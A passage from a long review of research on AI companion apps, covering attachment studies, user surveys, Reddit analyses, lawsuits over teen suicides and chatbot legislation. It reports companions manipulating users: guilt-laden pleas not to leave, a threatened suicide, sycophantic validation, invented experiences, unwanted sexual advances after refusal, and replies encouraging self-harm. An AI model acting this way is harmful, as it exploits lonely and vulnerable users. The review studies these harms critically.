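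Rapport was also the only one of seven outcomes that differed significantly by avatar type. Avatar type had no clear effect on trust, engagement or the sense of someone being there. If pictures had no effect and the seven tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be about 30% ($1 - 0.95^7$). I'd treat the rapport result as little more than a reason for a larger study.

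Brandt and Wang also tested a chatbot that kept adjusting its writing style to match the user's. People found it less satisfying, and less adaptive, than a chatbot with a steady style. The researchers suspect that the shifting style made the chatbot seem less coherent. A face that changed from one selfie to the next might have a similar effect, but they didn't test that.

In *I don't like my avatar* (2025), 22 people rated realistic avatars as giving a stronger sense of presence than cartoon ones, but as less appealing. This suggests that a photorealistic companion could seem more present without being better liked. However, the avatars in the study represented people, and viewers may react differently when they know an avatar doesn't represent anyone.

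Hamada and Gu have built Deskmate, a tool that could help researchers test the effect of moving faces on calls. It listens to the sound from a commercial voice service and moves an avatar's mouth in time with it, without changing the service. Researchers can randomly assign people to see no avatar, a still one or a moving one. The avatar may change how the conversations develop, so this comparison measures its total effect, including any change in what people say. To measure the effect of the face alone, researchers would have to play everyone the same recorded speech. Hamada and Gu have not yet tested whether an avatar affects people.

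### What a trial of selfies would need

None of these experiments isolates the effect of generated selfies. An avatar stays in the corner of the screen, whereas a selfie arrives as a message, supposedly taken at a particular moment in the companion's day. Meta's tests of pictures in chat came closer, but they measured how regularly people used the characters, and the images weren't necessarily selfies. Some users say pictures made a companion feel real, which is a good reason to test the effect in a trial.

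A selfie normally comes with words, such as "Just got home, thinking of you". The words might have most of the effect, so every group in a trial should receive the same message at the same time. What should vary is the picture:

| Group | What arrives with the message | What the comparison would show |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | The effect of the words alone |
| 2 | A picture of a room or a view | Whether any picture would do |
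| 3 | A selfie with a different face each time | Whether seeing a person matters |
| 4 | A selfie with the same face each time | Whether a lasting identity matters |

All four groups would need the same profile portrait. Otherwise, the selfies would also show users the companion's face for the first time. Sexual pictures need a separate study because they may foster attachment through desire. So do pictures that users request, since people who ask for a selfie are probably more involved already.

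The trial should last for weeks and include people who already use companions. It should measure all four markers of attachment, not only separation distress. To measure unearned trust, researchers could have the companion give advice of known quality and check whether selfies make people more likely to follow the bad advice. Spending is also worth recording, since apps sell these pictures.

The experiment would need many participants because the effects are probably small. Those in the three-week sycophancy study were about 0.2 SD. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size between two groups, researchers would need nearly 400 people in each group, or about 1,600 in total. They should then compare people by the group they were assigned to, without adjusting for how long they chatted, because the selfies might also affect chat time.

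## Surveys, chat records and users' own accounts

Most participants in the longer trials talked to a chatbot for a few minutes a day because researchers had asked them to. Surveys and interviews can reach people who chose a companion themselves and have used it for months or years. But without random assignment, it is harder to tell how the companion affected them.

### What Character.AI users say and what they type

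Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 US adults who had used Character.AI for more than a month and talked to at least three characters. Of these, 237 also donated chat records, which contained 464,687 messages in 4,664 sessions. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the final version in August 2026, and its numbers differ slightly from the preprint's.

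When the Stanford-led team asked users to pick one main reason for using the app, only 11.8% chose companionship. But when people described their most-used chatbot in their own words, 51.0% used terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner". Among those who donated chats, 92.9% had at least one conversation that a language model classified as companionship. People sought emotional or social support in 80.3% of the donated sessions and took part in romantic role-play in 68.0%.

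Someone can open the app mainly for fun and still call a character a friend, so these figures don't necessarily mean that users hide their motives or don't know them. The classifier may also put a user writing a love story between two vampires in the same category as one confiding in a partner. As an estimate of the share of users who have a bond with a character, 11.8% is probably too low and 92.9% is far too high.

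Nor were these mostly single people looking for a substitute partner, as 59.5% were in a romantic relationship.

### Companionship, confiding and well-being

The survey measured well-being with six questions about life satisfaction, mood, loneliness, support and belonging. People who used Character.AI mainly for companionship scored 0.48 points lower, apparently on a seven-point scale, than people who used it just as intensively for other reasons. The confidence interval for this difference is 0.25 to 0.70 points.

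"Intensity" here covers more than time. It combines daily use and the number of chatbots with questions about emotional connection and how far the app is part of someone's routine. Across the whole sample, more intense use went with higher well-being. The regression that allows this link to differ between the two groups is:

$$\text{well-being} = a + 0.30I - 0.40C - 0.31IC$$

$I$ is intensity, in standard deviations above or below the average. $C$ is 1 for people whose main purpose was companionship and 0 for everyone else, and $a$ covers age, gender and the other factors. For people with another purpose, one more standard deviation of intensity goes with 0.30 points more well-being. For companionship users the figure is 0.30 - 0.31, or almost nothing. A second regression does the same for willingness to disclose personal things:

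| One standard deviation more of | Other main purpose | Companionship |
|---|---|---|
| Intensity | +0.30 | -0.01 |
| Willingness to disclose | +0.08 | -0.30 |

The abstract describes the link between companionship and low well-being as stronger when use is intensive. Heavy and light companionship users felt about the same, but heavy use went with higher well-being among everyone else, which widened the gap between the two groups.

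The disclosure result is more worrying, because companionship users who were more willing to confide reported lower well-being. Among the donated chats with high disclosure, 60.8% involved emotional distress and 18.0% involved suicidal thoughts. This supports one part of the senators' argument, that people tell companions things to which a bad reply could be dangerous.

Both differences depend on the roughly 133 people who chose companionship as their main purpose. Neither was statistically significant when the team identified companionship from people's own descriptions instead.

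Friends and family mattered at least as much as the app. Users with one standard deviation more close friends and relatives scored about half a point higher on well-being. When the regression included this network but left out intensity, the companionship gap shrank to 0.22 points, so part of the original gap may exist because companionship users have fewer people to talk to. There was no sign that companions made up for a small network, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a modest effect.

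### Selection and reverse causation

Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) quotes Diyi Yang, whose lab ran the study, as saying that in many cases "people actually feel more lonely engaging with AI". A survey that measures everyone only once can't show whether engaging with AI made them lonelier.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 users have just been through a break-up and average 3 points on well-being, while the other 800 average 5. Half of the first group use the app mainly for companionship, compared with a tenth of the second. Companionship users will average 3.9 points and everyone else 4.8, even if the app has no effect on anyone's well-being.

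This is selection, since the two groups differed before they opened the app. It is also reverse causation if the misery led people to use a companion. Zhang and her co-authors adjusted for relationship status, but that adjustment can't distinguish someone whose partner left last week from someone who has been happily single for years. The same doubts apply to the favourable result, since people who are already cheerful and sociable may use every app more enthusiastically.

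A survey of current users also misses people who have left. Some may have quit because the companion made them feel worse, and others because they felt better and no longer needed it.

### The same users a year later

Surveying people twice helps with some of this. Researchers can then compare users who began equally unhappy and see whether the heavier users did worse later. But a break-up between the two surveys can still lower someone's mood and increase their use, and the researchers couldn't tell which change came first.

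Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users for *Living with AI Companions* and heard back from 439 of them about a year later. By then, 108 of the 439 had stopped using chatbots. Among the 331 who continued, the number who described their chatbots in terms of companionship rose from 173 to 217.

People who used chatbots more intensively at the start later disclosed more and used them more for companionship. Those who disclosed more at the start did not later use chatbots more intensively, and their companionship use was not clearly higher. These results are more consistent with involvement leading people to confide than with the idea, central to disclosure theory, that confiding creates involvement.

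The links with later well-being were small. After the model accounted for initial well-being and later use, initial use had no clear direct association with well-being a year later. It had an indirect association, because heavier initial use predicted heavier later use, which was associated with lower well-being. When the direct and indirect associations are combined, initial use that was one standard deviation more intense was associated with well-being about 0.06 standard deviations lower a year later.

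The paper's abstract attributes the links mainly to users spending less time with people in person. By the paper's estimates, this accounts for only a quarter to a third of the association between later use and well-being, though the rest was not statistically significant. The researchers measured in-person contact only in the second survey, when they also measured later use and well-being. The data would look the same if people who fell ill that autumn saw fewer friends, felt worse and talked to a chatbot more as a result.

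Dropout adds to the uncertainty. Nearly 60% of the original participants were no longer active on the recruitment site, and the most intensive users were among the least likely to return. The team applied a statistical correction, but it cannot show what happened to the people who left.

*Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a 12-month study of adults in four English-speaking countries. Loneliness seemed to lead people to seek companionship from chatbots, and this use seemed to make them lonelier over time.

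More frequent measurements can show how a relationship begins. *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 303 companion users, then had 110 of them chat once a week for four weeks with a plain chatbot called Study Bot. At first, participants saw Study Bot differently from their own companions. By the third week, their views of the two had begun to converge, and their views of their own companion strongly predicted their views of Study Bot.

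Much of the relationship seems to come from the user, since Study Bot was a generic program that people talked to only once a week. However, some people rate everything highly, which would also make the two sets of answers similar. Everyone in the study already used a companion, so it can't show whether newcomers would warm to Study Bot as quickly.

### Sixteen young adults with AI partners

Surveys provide little evidence about which features users respond to. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had begun a romantic relationship with an AI companion when they were between 18 and 25. Thirteen also kept a diary in which they pasted screenshots of their chats next to prompts, such as one for a bedtime conversation. Ten of the relationships were ongoing. Several participants had used a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude rather than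 a companion app.

**Expressive messages** mainly coaxed users to keep talking or pleaded for care. Companions ended almost every turn with a question, even at a natural stopping point. When a 19-year-old told his Grok companion that its words had made him feel better, it asked for more detail and told him it had all the time in the world for him. A 24-year-old told ChatGPT he was tired of studying. It replied that this made it wonder whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved, and he immediately asked what was worrying it.

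A 20-year-old woman said that her companion asked every morning whether she really loved him and refused to believe her answer. She came to think that he might need company more than she did. This is close to what De Freitas's caregiving explanation predicts. In his experiment, guilt explained none of the effect of needy messages, but the participants had just met the companion, while these users had known theirs for months.

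Needy companions also put people off. One woman's Character.AI companion threatened suicide when she tried to leave him, and she said this made her afraid to try another AI relationship. The character came from a book in which he has a mental illness, which may partly explain the threat. Another participant's companion would block her during arguments, and she used up her free messages winning him back, then had to pay for more.

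The clearest account of sycophantic replies leading to trust comes from a 23-year-old woman. She told her companion that she gave up easily, and he replied that retreating protected her and was "actually a very smart thing to do". She then trusted him more and asked for his judgement more often, although, as in Cheng's experiments, the agreement was no evidence of good judgement.

The woman whose companion needed daily reassurance went to him partly because he reliably agreed with her, for example by saying she was right when she described a problem with her boyfriend. She knew he was biased and went back anyway. Similarly, warning labels in Ibrahim's experiment did little to reduce a sycophantic chatbot's influence.

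**Pictures and animation** made companions seem more real to several participants. An 18-year-old man said that when his companion sent pictures, he "felt a bit more like I was speaking to a real person" and felt close to her. Another man chose Nomi over Replika for its lifelike photos. A third wanted to leave Kindroid but returned because its characters could wave and move their mouths as they talked.

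These are among the most direct statements users have made about companion selfies, and they suggest that pictures may have more than the small effect that theory predicts. But they are three people's explanations of their own behaviour. The man who returned to Kindroid, for example, may have missed the characters and named the animation because it was easiest to describe.

The findings include little about voice. The closest is the account of moving mouths on Kindroid, but it concerns how the characters looked. OpenAI's survey of heavy voice users is still better evidence, even though it covered ChatGPT rather than companion apps.

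Companions' made-up experiences also affected trust, though they don't fit neatly under any of the four features. One woman travelling alone sent her companion a photo of her surroundings. It recommended a Hunan restaurant nearby, and when she found the restaurant, it told her it had eaten there on a business trip. She knew the trip was invented, but she felt less lonely. A correct guess about a restaurant could easily make the companion's next recommendation seem more reliable than it is.

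Chen and Hiniker conclude that companies design companions to hold on to their users. Their evidence is stronger on what the companions wrote than on why they wrote it. A companion's follow-up question, for example, might come from engagement tuning, its persona or the model's ordinary assistant training. The evidence is also selective, because the researchers approached some people who had posted publicly about their relationships, and participants chose which chats to share.

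### Teenagers' posts and Replika screenshots

Two much larger studies of Reddit describe some of the same behaviour. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, searched 260 Reddit communities for posts about AI companions by people who were probably teenagers. They used a language model to estimate each poster's age from clues such as references to school or parents. The final set contained 17,053 quotations from 3,930 posts.

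Many of the posters felt responsible for the companion even though they knew it was artificial. One felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot. Another had a panic attack after waking up to find the site down, and others lost sleep or neglected their exams. Some said they couldn't remember whether something had happened in a chat or in real life, a confusion that Chen and Hiniker did not report.

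The posts can't show how common any of this is, because the researchers' search gave extra weight to posts that combined attachment with distress or social problems. Teenagers who enjoyed chatting and kept up their other activities were unlikely to appear.

The earlier study looked at conversations themselves. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of AI Companionship*, collected 35,390 excerpts of Replika conversations that 10,149 users had posted on Reddit between 2017 and March 2023. (This Zhang is Renwen Zhang of the National University of Singapore, not Yutong Zhang of the Stanford studies.) They found harmful behaviour by Replika in 29.3% of the excerpts. Iyer (2025), in *New Research Sheds Light on AI 'Companions'*, gives the breakdown:

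| Type of harmful behaviour | Share of harmful cases |
|---|---|
| Harassment and violence, including unwanted sexual advances | 34.3% |
| Relational transgression, such as control, manipulation or infidelity | 25.9% |
| Misinformation | 19.0% |
| Verbal abuse and hate | 9.4% |
| Encouraging substance abuse or self-harm | 7.4% |
| Privacy violations | 4.1% |

People post screenshots of chats that are funny, touching or shocking, and rarely of ordinary ones about dinner, so the 29% figure can't be taken as the share of all Replika conversations that were harmful. Much of the material also comes from older, cruder versions of the app.

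The researchers distinguished four roles that Replika played in these cases. It was a perpetrator when it produced the harmful content itself, an instigator when it started something harmful without carrying it out, a facilitator when it actively helped with harm the user had begun, and an enabler when it only encouraged or endorsed that harm. Enabling is the closest to sycophancy. It calls for a different remedy from perpetration, because a filter that catches abusive messages could easily miss a friendly message that approves of a dangerous plan.

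All three studies found unwanted sexual behaviour by chatbots. A teenager set up a character as a parent, and the chatbot kept making the relationship sexual. Two of the women Chen and Hiniker interviewed told their companions to stop, and the companions apologised or argued and then carried on. Because these reports come from different apps, users and years, a single faulty product can't explain them. This behaviour may drive people away, so it is better evidence of harm than of attachment.

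### When Replika changed

A user's decision to start or stop using a companion reflects their mood and circumstances. But when a company changes the companion for everyone at once, users don't choose the timing, so researchers can treat the change as a natural experiment.

In February 2023, Luka removed erotic role-play from Replika, a feature paying users had used for flirting and sexual conversation. The companions kept their names and faces but began refusing advances they had previously accepted. Users wrote that their companions had been "lobotomized" and that they felt "sexually rejected", according to *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026).

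*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024) uses the update to test whether changing a companion's identity can cause mourning and worse mental health. *Alignment Is Not Enough* reports as the main result that the share of posts about mental health on Replika's Reddit forum rose fivefold, from 0.13% to 0.65%, though this amounts to about five extra posts in every thousand.

The timing strongly suggests that the update caused the rise. But the update may also have led distressed users who normally only read the forum to start posting. The figures therefore show that the update upset people, but not what share of Replika's users it upset.

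Some of the anger was surely about losing a feature people had paid for. De Freitas describes a study that tried to separate this from grief. Replika users rated how disappointed they would be to lose their companion and how much they would mourn it, and did the same for other things they liked, such as an app, a car or a game character. They expected to be about as disappointed to lose the companion as the other things, but to mourn it more than anything except a pet. The users were predicting their reactions to a loss they hadn't experienced, but ordinary annoyance at a worse product would have shown up as disappointment.

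Bugs and new restrictions also left Replika users feeling betrayed or abandoned. Henriksen, Asadi and colleagues found this in *I tell him everything that I do*, an analysis of 111 Reddit posts about the app from 2023 and 2024, with their comments. The same users had shared details of their mental health and sexual preferences with Replika.

### The loss of GPT-4o

OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model in August 2025, then restored GPT-4o for paying users after protests. It retired GPT-4o in February 2026. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports that users posting under the hashtag #keep4o described GPT-4o as a companion or a substitute therapist and its successors as "cold" and "soulless".

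Some of the messages expressed grief. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) quotes a user who had named the model Hugh and wished for "a chance to say goodbye". In *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), which compares Japanese and English comments on the August switch, a Japanese user reported crying all morning. Other commenters complained only that the new model reasoned badly or contradicted itself.

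GPT-4o was a general-purpose assistant with no avatar and no relationship levels, so people can evidently grieve for a chatbot that lacks most of a companion app's features. Those features may still make the reaction stronger. De Freitas reports that the Replika update produced more sadness than the switch to GPT-5 and more talk of having lost the companion's personality altogether. After both changes, signs of poor mental health were more common among people who wrote about the chatbot as an attachment figure. But the two changes also differed in what users lost, so the comparison can't show how much any one feature contributed.

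*A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads* (2026) argues that this loss is unusual because it is sudden, affects every user at once and gets little sympathy. Psychologists call grief that others don't recognise "disenfranchised". The paper overstates its evidence when it calls these events "clear empirical proof" of severe physiological disruption, since forum posts don't measure physiology.

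How the relationship ends may also matter. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), an analysis of online companion communities, found that users who strongly believed in their companion's humanlike qualities tended to feel intense grief. Users who thought a change to their companion was reversible got stuck trying to fix it, while those who ended the relationship themselves showed more closure. But people who choose to leave have often already lost interest, so better goodbyes might not help others as much.

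These reactions are stronger evidence of separation distress than the measure in Kirk's trial, which relied on one statement, because people were responding to a real loss. But they are evidence of only one of the four markers of attachment. *Alignment Is Not Enough* cites the Laestadius study of Replika posts as evidence that some users also treated the app as a safe haven and a secure base, but those posts came from an earlier period.

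The two withdrawals show a specific danger in becoming attached to a commercial product. The company can change it overnight, and a user who relied on it for comfort then loses that comfort when they need it most. Users' grief does not show that the bond was bad for them, since people also mourn good friendships, and someone may be devastated to lose a companion because it was helping.

### Users who say they benefit

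In many of the same studies, users also said that their companions helped them. In the first Stanford survey, many people described emotional support, less loneliness and better moods, though others reported excessive use or withdrawal from friends. Chen and Hiniker interviewed an autistic 20-year-old whose Kindroid companion claimed that, like him, it had had an unsupportive family. The shared past was invented, but he said that talking about it helped his mental health and was worth the 40 dollars he paid.

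Some of the teenagers' posts come closer to showing a secure base. One user practised romantic conversations with a character and then felt confident enough to tell a crush about their feelings. Another tried out different pronouns in a chat and came to understand their gender better. Others used fictional scenes to approach painful experiences they could not yet discuss directly. In each case the companion helped with something outside the app, which measures of comfort or closeness do not capture.

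Some users also objected to protections that took this help away. The debate about young users centred on risk both before and after Character.AI ended open-ended chat for minors, but one minor in the Reddit study said a restricted app had helped them manage their mental health. Several posters supported limits on sexual content but opposed losing everything else.

Favourable self-reports have the same weaknesses. A user can enjoy a companion without noticing that they see their friends less, and someone who feels better after three months might have recovered anyway. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes a study that combined interviews with an analysis of Reddit users' language over time. The interviewees valued the validation and the chance to rehearse social situations. But after people began using companions, their posts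 contained more language about loneliness and suicidal thoughts than those of similar users, and expressed grief more openly. The same person could feel comforted by a companion and still become more distressed. Matching people on their earlier posts also can't rule out a crisis that began just before they downloaded the app.

Satisfied users are probably the hardest group to study. Someone who chats with a character for twenty minutes before bed and feels fine has little reason to post about it, so studies of Reddit posts will mostly miss them. These studies will also miss people who have stopped seeing their friends and don't consider this a problem.

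## Deaths, lawsuits and legal limits on the features

The worst outcomes are too rare for most trials and surveys to capture, and people who have died can't be surveyed. Most of what is known about these cases comes from lawsuits and from chat logs that families found afterwards.

### A death in Florida

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of talking to characters on Character.AI, especially one based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google that October.

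In the chat logs quoted in her complaint, the character told him it loved him, and he told it about his suicidal thoughts. In their last exchange, it urged him to "come home" to it, a phrase that a filter for self-harm language would probably miss. The logs are good evidence for two steps in the senators' argument, a bond and a dangerous disclosure, but they can't show how he would have fared without the app.

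The complaint claims much more, alleging that the company knew its design was dangerous and that the boy had become dependent on its characters, according to Tech Policy Press' *Megan Garcia v. Character Technologies, Et Al*. The Center for Humane Technology, a campaign group on Garcia's side, emphasises anthropomorphic design most in its *Litigation Case Study*. Character.AI had marketed its chatbots as "AI that feels alive".

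In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of the case. She allowed claims including wrongful death, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025), and dismissed one for intentional infliction of emotional distress. A judge deciding a motion to dismiss must assume the plaintiff's allegations are true and decide only whether they would amount to a legal claim, so the ruling did not determine what caused the death.

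Conway let the product-liability claims proceed where they concerned defects in the app rather than ideas its characters expressed. A missing age check is clearly a matter of design. A character's "I love you" is harder to classify, because it is both something the character expressed and a result of how the company built the character.

Character.AI had argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech bars such suits. Conway was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that a language model's output is speech, which left the question open. FIRE, a free-speech group, calls her analysis cursory in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* and notes that the First Amendment has barred similar claims against other media for decades. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, warns that early wins like this one may give plaintiffs false hope. Character.AI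 settled several families' lawsuits early in 2026, Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*. As a result, no jury weighed the evidence and no appeal court resolved the dispute.

### A death in Belgium

In March 2023 the Belgian newspaper *La Libre* reported the suicide of a man in his thirties who had been extremely anxious about climate change and had spent about six weeks confiding in a character on Chai. The character was called Eliza but has no other connection to Weizenbaum's program. In messages that his widow shared with the paper, the character suggested that he loved it more than his wife, much like the jealous companion in Knox's causal diagram.

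His widow believed he would still be alive without the chatbot. But his anxiety began before he used the app, and it may have led both to his use of it and to his death. The surveys have the same selection problem, and a single case has no comparison group to help address it. Chai later added a message directing users who mention suicide to help.

He was also an adult with a family, so a ban on companions for minors would not have affected him.

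### What the later suits blame

After Garcia sued Character.AI, other families and state authorities did too. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by JCOTS, the technology commission that advises Virginia's legislature, describes the state cases.

| Suit against Character.AI | What it blames |
|---|---|
| Garcia, Florida (2024) | Humanlike characters, and manipulative and sexual conversations |
| Two families, Texas (2024) | Among other things, a character's sympathy with a boy's anger about limits on his screen time |
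| Family of a 13-year-old girl who died by suicide, Colorado (2025) | Expressive language and role play that isolated her, and a failure to get her help |
| Kentucky (January 2026) | Deceptive and addictive design that hooks minors |
| Pennsylvania's medical board (May 2026) | A character that presented itself as a "Doctor of Psychiatry" |

The Texas complaint comes closest to blaming sycophancy. NPR reported that the suit accuses the chatbot of hinting that the boy should kill his parents. A companion could have told him that the limits sounded frustrating without endorsing his anger.

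Pennsylvania's case is about unearned trust. It may be the easiest to prove because the board needs to show that a character claimed a medical qualification it didn't have, whereas a family has to show that a death would not have happened without the chatbot. Florida's attorney general made a similar claim in June 2026, suing OpenAI for promoting ChatGPT in ways that lead people to believe it has clinical expertise.

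Voice calls and selfies play little part in these accounts. Setzer died four months before Character.AI launched two-way calls, so calls can't have contributed to his death.

### What a case can and can't establish

These logs are enough to show that some users form intense bonds and confide suicidal thoughts, and that a companion may respond badly. They can't be used to estimate how often this happens, because families whose children used the app without trouble have no reason to publish the chats.

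A list of deaths alone can't show whether Character.AI caused them. Dupré reports that a group of state attorneys general counts 2.1 million accounts on the app belonging to American minors. At 5 suicides per 100,000 people a year, a cautious rate for American teenagers, roughly 105 people in a group that size would die by suicide each year even if the app had no effect. Many accounts are probably dormant or duplicates, so the real number would be lower. If the app raised the risk by a tenth, about ten more people would die each year, but nobody could identify them from the logs. Any deaths the app prevented wouldn't appear in lawsuits either.

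JCOTS describes a 2026 study of more than 390,000 messages from 19 people who said that long chatbot use had severely harmed them. When users disclosed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm in 56.4% of cases and encouraged or facilitated it in almost 10%. The rates are probably better among ordinary users, since the study selected people who reported harm. But the chatbots failed to discourage self-harm too often for the problem to be a single unusual reply.

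A 2025 study, also described by JCOTS, avoided that selection bias by simulating crises. Researchers posed as teenagers dealing with suicidal thoughts, sexual assault or substance use and tested 15 companion chatbots and 10 general-purpose assistants.

| What the chatbot did | Companions | Assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Responded appropriately | 22.2% | More than 80% |
| Recognised the need for clinical help | 40.0% | 90.0% |
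| Named a specific place to get help | 11.1% | 73.3% |

The percentages are consistent with one test per chatbot for each crisis, in which case 22.2% would be 10 of 45 conversations. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, even in so small a sample. It is the best support so far for the senators' claim that companions are "wholly unqualified" to discuss such subjects, and it also shows that better responses were already technically possible.

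### Character.AI's ban on minors, bankruptcy and sale

On 29 October 2025, a day after senators introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18, and it did so the following month. The restriction went much further than the parental summaries it had offered when the senators first wrote to the company.

Like Replika's update in 2023, the ban could have been a natural experiment, since it cut off 17-year-olds but not 18-year-olds. If researchers had been measuring both groups' sleep, mood and time with friends, a sudden gap between them would have been much better evidence than a survey of willing users. The researchers would have needed data from the company or a survey already under way.

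A year later the company was bankrupt. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), published on 12 October, it blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". Besides facing lawsuits, it was losing 8 to 9 million dollars a month, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026).

Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a new company backed by an investment fund, won the auction for the platform with a bid of more than 32 million dollars, including 24.7 million in cash. Disney bid 20 million for a licence to some of the technology. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), Character.ai promises that users will keep their characters and chat histories, and that the buyer will not receive the accounts or data of under-18s. The sale still needed a judge's approval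 at a hearing set for 7 and 8 December 2026.

Forty-two state attorneys general opposed Character.AI's December bankruptcy sale. By their count, the company's chat histories come from more than 21 million American accounts, and many contain things people had told nobody else. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, quotes a character posing as a therapist, which promised consumer groups' testers that "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." A company cannot guarantee that if it might later have to sell its records to pay creditors.

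Leaving minors' accounts out of the sale helps only if the company can identify them, and a child who entered a false date of birth may count as an adult. The sale also includes the AI models, which Jones argues the company may have built partly from data it had no legal right to collect. Deleting an account does not remove what a model has already learned from it.

### The Senate after the letter

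On 16 September 2025 a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held a hearing on the harm chatbots cause. Garcia (2025) objected, among other things, to chatbot memory that "captures a psychiatric profile of our kids". In written testimony for Common Sense Media, Torney (2025) told the senators that companions create dependency by claiming feelings, constantly validating users' emotions and asking follow-up questions. This testimony addressed expressive messages and sycophancy far more directly than the four questions in the April letter.

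Torney also said that safeguards weaken in long conversations because the growing chat history pushes the safety instructions out of the model's working memory. This can happen, but an app can avoid it by resending the instructions with every message, as it does with the persona.

The same month, the FTC ordered several companies to explain how they test and limit chatbots that act as companions. JCOTS lists Alphabet, Character.AI, Meta, Instagram, OpenAI, Snap and Elon Musk's AI company. The list does not include Luka or Chai, two of the three companies in the senators' letter.

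In October, California's two senators, Alex Padilla and Adam Schiff, asked the FTC to broaden the inquiry and examine how engagement-driven design might prolong children's exposure to harm. In their letter, published by Senator Schiff's office (2025), they discussed the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had confided in ChatGPT, so by then Padilla's concern extended to general-purpose assistants.

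The most useful request was for the number of heavy users who abruptly stopped using the service after companies had flagged them for self-harm. Those totals could begin to show how often such cases occur, which individual cases can't. They would still need careful interpretation, because a teenager who suddenly stops chatting may have died, recovered or had their phone taken away.

Several bills followed:

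| Bill | What it would do about companions | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| GUARD Act | Ban them for minors; make chatbots tell all users that they are AI | Through committee, April 2026 |
| KIDS Act | Require AI disclosure; give minors crisis resources and break reminders after three hours | Passed by the House |
| SAFE BOTs Act | Set similar rules for minors, order a four-year study of chatbots and mental health, and override state laws on the same matters | Introduced |
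| SAFE KIDS Act | Set child-safety rules, aimed partly at emotional dependence | Introduced June 2026 |
| Kim–Husted bill | Require parental safeguards and prohibit romantic interactions with children | Introduced July 2026 |

The GUARD Act would also impose criminal penalties on companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or solicit them to harm themselves, according to *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), published by the senator's office. The committee passed the bill unanimously. It was placed on the Senate calendar on 11 May, the latest step listed in Congress Docket's *GUARD Act*, an unofficial tracker.

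The House and Senate disagree about how strict to be. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that a Senate committee approved four child-safety proposals, some covering chatbots, and that several senators had called the House's package "toothless". Mollenkamp (2026), in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*, reports that by mid-November senators hoped to pass one online safety measure as part of the annual defence bill. But that measure concerns child sexual exploitation, not AI companions. None of the bills in the table appears to have become law by early December 2026.

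### Which rules reach which feature

The states have moved faster. JCOTS counts 16 that had passed chatbot laws by the end of July 2026. California's is the main model for the others, and California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) is short enough to check feature by feature. (Its sponsor, the state senator Steve Padilla, is a different person from Alex Padilla.)

Companies must tell users that a companion is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. Most adult Replika users know they are talking to an AI, so this duty may hardly apply to them. When a company knows that a user is a minor, it must always disclose that the companion is AI and, by default, remind the user every three hours of continuous use to take a break. It must also take reasonable measures to stop the companion from producing sexually explicit images for minors.

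The company must have a protocol for responding to suicidal thoughts from users of any age. From July 2027 it must also report how many times it referred users to crisis services, but it does not have to report how many users it has or what happened to the people it referred. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

An earlier draft of California's law also restricted unpredictable rewards and encouragement to use the app more, according to a California Legislature analysis, but the final text has neither restriction. JCOTS reports that several advocacy groups withdrew their support after changes the industry had asked for. Some later state laws and proposals limit unpredictable rewards and manipulative design for minors, so California may eventually add similar limits.

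New York's law, passed earlier in 2025, requires companion apps to make reasonable efforts to detect and respond to suicidal thoughts. Apps must also tell users of every age that they are not talking to a human, at the start of a conversation (once a day is enough) and every three hours after that. The notice can be spoken, so it also works for voice calls.

China's December 2025 draft rules for humanlike AI services go further. They would forbid companies from designing services with the goal of replacing social contact or making users emotionally dependent. They would also require a reminder after two hours of continuous use, a guardian's consent before minors use emotional companions, and an easy exit when a user asks to leave.

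| Feature | California | New York | China's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expressive messages | AI disclosure in some cases | AI disclosure for everyone | No designing for dependence |
| Sycophantic replies | No specific rule | No specific rule | No manipulating users into unreasonable decisions |
| Generated selfies | Limits on sexual images for known minors | No specific rule | No specific rule |
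| Voice calls | General rules apply | Notice may be spoken | General rules apply |
| Pleas not to leave | No specific rule | No specific rule | Companies must let users exit |

Neither American law covers sycophantic replies or manipulative farewells, the two features whose effects have the best experimental evidence. The Chinese draft covers both, but it also expects companies to assess users' emotions and how dependent they are. To do that, a company would have to analyse private conversations closely and find a reliable way to tell dependence from fondness, which researchers still argue about.

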